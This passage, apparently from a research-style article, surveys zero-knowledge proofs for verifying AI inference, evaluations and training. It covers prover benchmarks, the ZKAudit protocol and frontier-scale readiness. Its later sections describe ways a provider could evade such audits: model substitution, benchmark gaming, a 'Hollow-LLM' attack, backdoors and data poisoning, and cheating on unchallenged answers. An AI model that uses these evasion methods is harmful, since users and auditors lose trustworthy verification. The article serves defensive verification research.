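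On a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory, ZKTorch proved GPT-2 in 599 seconds, about six times faster than zkml, which took 3,601. Verification took 12 seconds with ZKTorch and 19 with zkml. This is the closest available test of TensorPlonk's components against the group's earlier compiler. It suggests that cq and cqlin alone are unlikely to make proving a complete language model 1,000 times faster. It doesn't refute the 1,000-times claim, because ZKTorch also has to prove attention and fold the proofs, and the claim may concern a different model.

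The ZKTorch paper also gives a time of 159 seconds per token for zkml on GPT-2, which seems to conflict with the 3,601 seconds. The larger number is the time for one complete proof on the ZKTorch server, and it is close to the 3,652 seconds in the zkml paper. Chen and colleagues don't give the hardware or input length for the 159 seconds. The two times would agree if the complete proof covered about 23 tokens, but the zkml paper lists 188.9 million operations for this model, or 2.3 per weight, which looks like a single token. The 159 seconds therefore probably come from a different setup. Chen and colleagues use that figure only to argue that zkml is faster than ezkl, so the fair measure of ZKTorch's gain is its 599 seconds against zkml's 3,601 seconds.

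The two papers also list different sizes for GPT-2, with 117 million weights in the ZKTorch paper and 81.3 million in the zkml paper. The smaller number is probably right, because both papers report the same number of operations and Kang linked to the distilled version of the model when announcing zkml's GPT-2 proofs.

ZKTorch's other results show how much the shape of the computation matters:

| Model | Weights | Input | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
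|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1 token | 880 s | 27 s | 4.9 MB |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s | 100 s | 22.9 MB |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 224 × 224 image | 6,271 s | 63 s | 85 KB |

Llama-2-7B has about 64 times as many weights as BERT but took only three times as long to prove. In a direct circuit, proving time would have grown roughly in proportion to the number of weights. ResNet-50 is far smaller than either but took the longest of the three, because it applies its filters at thousands of positions. The slowest model in the paper, 3D-UNet, which processes three-dimensional medical scans, took 6.6 days to prove and four hours to verify. These times exclude preprocessing.

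How a system arranges the blocks can matter more than which blocks it uses. ZKTorch's compiler rewrites a model before proving it, for instance by replacing the eight operations of the GELU function with one lookup. Without these rewrites, proving BERT took 52,977 seconds, about 60 times as long.

### Provers in 2026

By late 2026, other systems could prove larger models in far less time. Xia and colleagues collected the reported performance figures. zkLLM and a system from the company Attestable run on GPUs, while zkGPT, DeepProve and zkAgent run on ordinary processors.

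| System | Model | Hardware | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 0.019 s |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU, 40 GB | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | About 0.68 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | CPU server | 0.34 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the systems differ in security level, number format and input length. zkLLM's figure comes from a single pass over 2,048 tokens, which took 803 seconds and produced a proof of under 200 kilobytes. Attestable proves 53 tokens per second, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes. Xia and colleagues inferred from the size of zkGPT's matrices that its input was 32 tokens.

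Even so, DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per token, about 470 times faster than the 159 seconds quoted for zkml. If zkml's 3,601-second proof covered a single token, the speedup is over 10,000 times. So speedups on the scale claimed in TensorPlonk's title did arrive within about three years, though the machines differ and the newer systems prove many tokens at once.

They came largely from a different kind of proof. According to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models, including zkLLM and DeepProve, use sumcheck, a protocol for proving that a long list of terms adds up to a claimed total. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. Unlike with cqlin, the prover's work still grows with the number of matrix entries, but it is field arithmetic, which takes much less computation than multiplying curve points.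 Sumcheck also works when neither matrix is known in advance, so it can handle attention.

Xia and colleagues measured where six provers spend their time and found that which operation takes longest depends on the proof system and the length of the input. In the fine-tuning proofs they measured, the time spent opening commitments to the fixed weights stayed almost the same from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Longer inputs therefore need less time per token for these openings.

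GPUs speed up proving less than they speed up running models. Their fastest units multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, so GPU provers run almost entirely on the slower integer units. Memory also limits the prover, because it has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover processes one layer at a time. For a model with 13 billion weights, a 40-gigabyte GPU was too small.

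Speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues cite GPU studies in which faster curve arithmetic made polynomial transforms the slowest step, and faster sumcheck made commitments the slowest. Only three of the 20 hardware accelerators they reviewed had been tested on machine-learning models, all convolutional networks. The speedups reported for the others may therefore not carry over to language models.

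## Using the proofs to check and audit a deployed model

Kang supports these proofs because he thinks people should be able to check decisions that affect them. In *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023), he compares this to hospitals, where patients can request their records if their care goes wrong. Patients would want the same accountability from a medical model. Kang said proofs would let an auditor tell "with certainty" whether a company such as Twitter had done the right thing, but that they are not a panacea.

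### Checking Twitter's ranking

In spring 2023 Twitter published the code that selects and ranks posts for its "For You" page, but not the weights of the ranking model. That April, Kang and three co-authors proposed a way for users to check the ranking anyway:

1. Twitter publishes a commitment to its ranking model.
2. A user who suspects censorship requests proofs for the missing tweet and for the tweets on their page.
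3. Twitter runs the model on each tweet and returns the scores, the input features and the proofs.
4. The user checks the proofs against the commitment and compares the scores.

Suppose the tweets on the page scored 0.61, 0.55 and 0.48, and the missing one scored 0.58. The committed model would have ranked the missing tweet second, so some other part of the system must have left it out. A score of 0.20 would be harder to interpret. The model might have scored the tweet low for ordinary reasons, but Twitter could also have trained the model to score such tweets low or given it false features.

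Twitter had not released its weights, so the demonstration used another trained model. Proving was slow, so the authors made three proofs in advance, but verifying one took 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop. They left the rest of the pipeline unproved, including the step that picks candidate tweets, and suggested that other tools could cover it. The scheme also needs Twitter's cooperation, because only the owner of the weights can make the proofs.

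### Verified evaluations

The Twitter check shows which model ranked a tweet, but not how well the model performs. South and colleagues address this by tying a benchmark score to the same commitment. The provider runs its model on a public test set and proves that the committed model produced each output. Anyone can then verify the proofs and calculate the score. Later, a user who receives an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same model gives that answer to the user's question.

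The provider can publish the proofs as a bundle, which reveals every output. A competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model, but outsiders could also look for problems that the provider didn't report, such as lower face recognition accuracy for some groups. The provider can instead use another circuit to check all the proofs and reveal only the final score. This takes more computation, and an auditor has to check the scoring code too.

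An evaluation needs a proof for every test input, so proving time grows in proportion to the size of the test set. South and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per proof for a network with 3,600 weights, so 10,000 test images would take 50 minutes. A proof for nanoGPT takes 2,781 seconds, so 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. Longer answers need a proof for every token, although the provider can make these proofs in parallel because it already knows the whole answer.

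Users don't have to wait for the proofs. In what South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the provider answers immediately, keeps the input and output, and makes the proof later if someone asks for it. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because the proof shows that the provider has the committed model and that this model can produce the answer, but not that the provider used it to answer at the time.

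### How many answers to challenge

Challenging a random sample of answers takes much less computation than proving every answer. If 1% of answers come from the wrong model, 300 random challenges have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of them. The table uses the 599 seconds that Chen and colleagues report for one ZKTorch proof of GPT-2.

| Wrong answers | Challenges | Chance of catching one | Proving time |
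|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 21 days |

The number of challenges needed depends on the share of wrong answers, not the total number of answers, so a service with a billion users needs no more challenges than a small one. The proving times are based on one proof per answer. If every token needed its own proof, proving 300 answers of 200 tokens each would take more than a year on one machine.

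Newer provers reduce this a great deal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, 300 challenges would take under eight hours and cost about $19. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

The calculation only works if the provider fixes its answers before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could run the correct model on the sampled questions and replace its earlier answers. To prevent this, the provider can publish a commitment to each day's questions and answers before a public source of randomness picks which ones to prove. Users should also check that the commitment contains the answers they received, because the provider could commit to correct answers but send users different ones.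 If the model picks its words at random, the random seed must be fixed as well. Solberg derives it from a number that the user supplies.

A substituted model also goes unnoticed whenever its answer matches the advertised model's. If a cheaper model agrees with the advertised one 80% of the time and is used for 1% of answers, only 0.2% of all answers are detectably different. The chance that 300 challenges catch one falls to about 45%, and getting back to 95% takes about 1,500 challenges. This matters most for classifiers, which have few possible outputs, so their answers are much more likely to match by chance than long texts are.

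Someone also has to pay for the proofs. South and colleagues suggest that users pay for challenges and receive a reward of c/p when an audit fails, where c is the cost of a proof. Users would break even on average if p is the chance that a challenge exposes a wrong answer. If that chance is 1%, the reward would be 100 times the cost of a proof. If the provider is honest, users would pay for challenges and never receive a reward, so regulators or the provider may have to fund routine checks.

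### Auditing the training data with ZKAudit

Some questions are about the training data, such as whether a company trained on someone's copyrighted pictures. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), which Kang co-wrote, introduces ZKAudit, a two-stage protocol that extends the proofs to training.

1. **Training.** The provider commits to each item in its dataset. A public source of randomness determines the order in which training uses the items. The provider then proves each step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
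2. **Audit.** A user sends the provider a function to compute on the hidden data and weights. The provider returns the result with a proof that it used the committed ones.

Training needs more precise arithmetic than inference because each step changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore round to the nearest integer instead of always rounding down, which raised accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points in a test on ImageNet models. Each extra bit of precision nearly doubles the proving time. Proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at a scale factor of 2¹² and 328 seconds at 2¹⁵.

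At the higher precision, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. It was 38.5% instead of 39.0% on skin diseases, 79.7% instead of 80.4% on flowers, and 49.8% instead of 50.4% on cars. A film recommender did as well as its ordinary counterpart. The group then ran these audits:

| Audit | What it computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 points | An item's rank, from 600 samples | $0.42 |
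| Censorship, within 1 point | An item's rank, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Similarity of each flower picture to a protected one | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after retraining with altered inputs or settings | $8,456 |

The sample sizes for the censorship audit correspond to 90% confidence. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points, much smaller than the limits.

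The cheaper audits leave out the cost of proving the training. The counterfactual audit cost $8,456 and includes two proved training runs, which suggests that proving one training run of the film recommender cost about $4,200. For the image models, proved training cost at least $282 to keep accuracy within 1% of normal. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. This comparison is too favorable to their method, because a financial audit covers a whole company, while theirs covered a small recommender with 6,040 users and 3,706 films.

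ZKAudit lets training start from a public model, and the copyright audit doesn't cover the pictures used to train that model. The audit's result also depends on how the audit function measures similarity, so an altered copy of a copyrighted picture might go undetected.

Later work extends proofs of training to language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion. These times are for one challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny part of a training run, so they don't show that proving a large model's entire training run is practical.

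### What a valid proof leaves open

**The committed model may be bad.** South and colleagues point out that a provider could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmarks and then serve that same model, so every proof would be valid. The obvious remedy is to choose the test questions after the provider has committed to the model. A regulator could also stop providers from training on a test set by keeping it private and publishing only its hash.

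Hidden weights also allow the Hollow-LLM attack described in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), in which a provider fills a large public architecture with zeros or simple patterns. The model looks large but takes little computation to run. Good tests should expose a hollow model that performs badly, but they are less useful against a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on particular inputs. ZKAudit's random ordering prevents attackers from planting a backdoor through the order of the training data, but it does not stop them from poisoning the data itself.

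**The inputs may be false.** A proof can be valid even if the model used false data, such as a wrong engagement count that could lower a tweet's score. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest combining ZKAudit with vSQL, which proves the results of database queries, and with general-purpose proofs for the steps that turn raw data into model inputs. Cameras and audio recorders can sign photographs and recordings when they capture them. Editing breaks the signature, but a proof can show that the edited version came from a signed original.

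In June 2023, Kang and two co-authors edited three 30-second audio clips and proved that they had only cut out an echo and merged the clips, without revealing the originals. Microphones that sign recordings did not exist, so they signed the clips with cryptocurrency wallets. Even a microphone that signs its recordings could record a fake voice played through a loudspeaker.

In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) propose linking every stage from data collection to inference, with each proof taking the previous stage's committed output as its input. They found that nobody had yet built such a pipeline in full.

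**The provider may have cheated on unchallenged answers.** Random challenges limit how often a provider can cheat, but they don't prove that any particular unchallenged answer was computed honestly. Checks that need less computation would allow more challenges. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. However, each check reveals the weights and values along the sampled path.

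**The proved model may differ from the served one.** Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, so results can depend on the GPU program or the other requests in a batch. One different token changes all the later ones. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If an honest provider served the original and proved the integer version, about 41 of 300 one-token challenges would fail. A user trying to detect a 1% rate of wrong answers could not tell these failures from cheating.

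Solberg's remedy is to serve the integer model itself, which makes the match exact but loses some accuracy. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Song instead keeps the ordinary floating-point model. The provider commits to the values from the actual run, then proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within a rounding tolerance. In 3.8 million test computations, no honest one fell outside the tolerance. But the guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

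**The proof software may have bugs.** Kang and his co-authors warned that the code for their audio demonstration was unaudited and should not be used in production. One remedy is to have a computer check the mathematics. The developers of FlashProve, a prover described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to Solberg, they tested the programs that implement the protocol but did not prove them correct.

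Song's machine-checked proofs have a similar gap. They don't connect the code that builds the circuits to the formal description, so a missing constraint could go unnoticed. Song also tried 14 ways of cheating, and the verifier rejected them all. Such tests are useful, but they only cover attacks the developer thought of.

### Readiness at frontier scale

In *Beyond Training*, a feasibility study from September 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI models in use. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and cryptographically verifiable evaluation results were both rated "requires R&D", which means roughly five to ten years of further work. None of the four providers in the study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari argues that the basic cryptography works, but that proofs for frontier models need orders of magnitude more time and computation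 than is commercially viable.

Ansari described the existing demonstrations as limited to small models, but in November Anthropic released FlashProve, which hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

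Cost is still a serious objection. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an optimised server needs to process the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would be extremely expensive, and proving even 1% of them would nearly double the provider's computing costs. But a few hundred random challenges a month would cost a large provider very little. Ansari's rating seems right for proofs attached to every answer but too pessimistic for spot checks.

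### Trusted hardware and re-running the model

Ansari thinks trusted hardware is closer to use, about two to three years away. The model runs in a protected part of the chip, which signs a statement of what code it ran. This takes far less computation than a proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 showing that it reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But users have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to physical leaks. The method also works only on certain chips, and none of the four providers offered it through their model interfaces.

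Re-running the model is another option that takes little compute. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker runs the same model on the same text and compares fingerprints, allowing for small differences between GPUs. In the developers' tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision without false alarms, and checking was much faster than generating the text. But the checker needs the weights and the full prompt. For a closed model, that means finding an auditor whom the provider trusts with its weights and the public trusts to report honestly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that such an auditor often doesn't exist.
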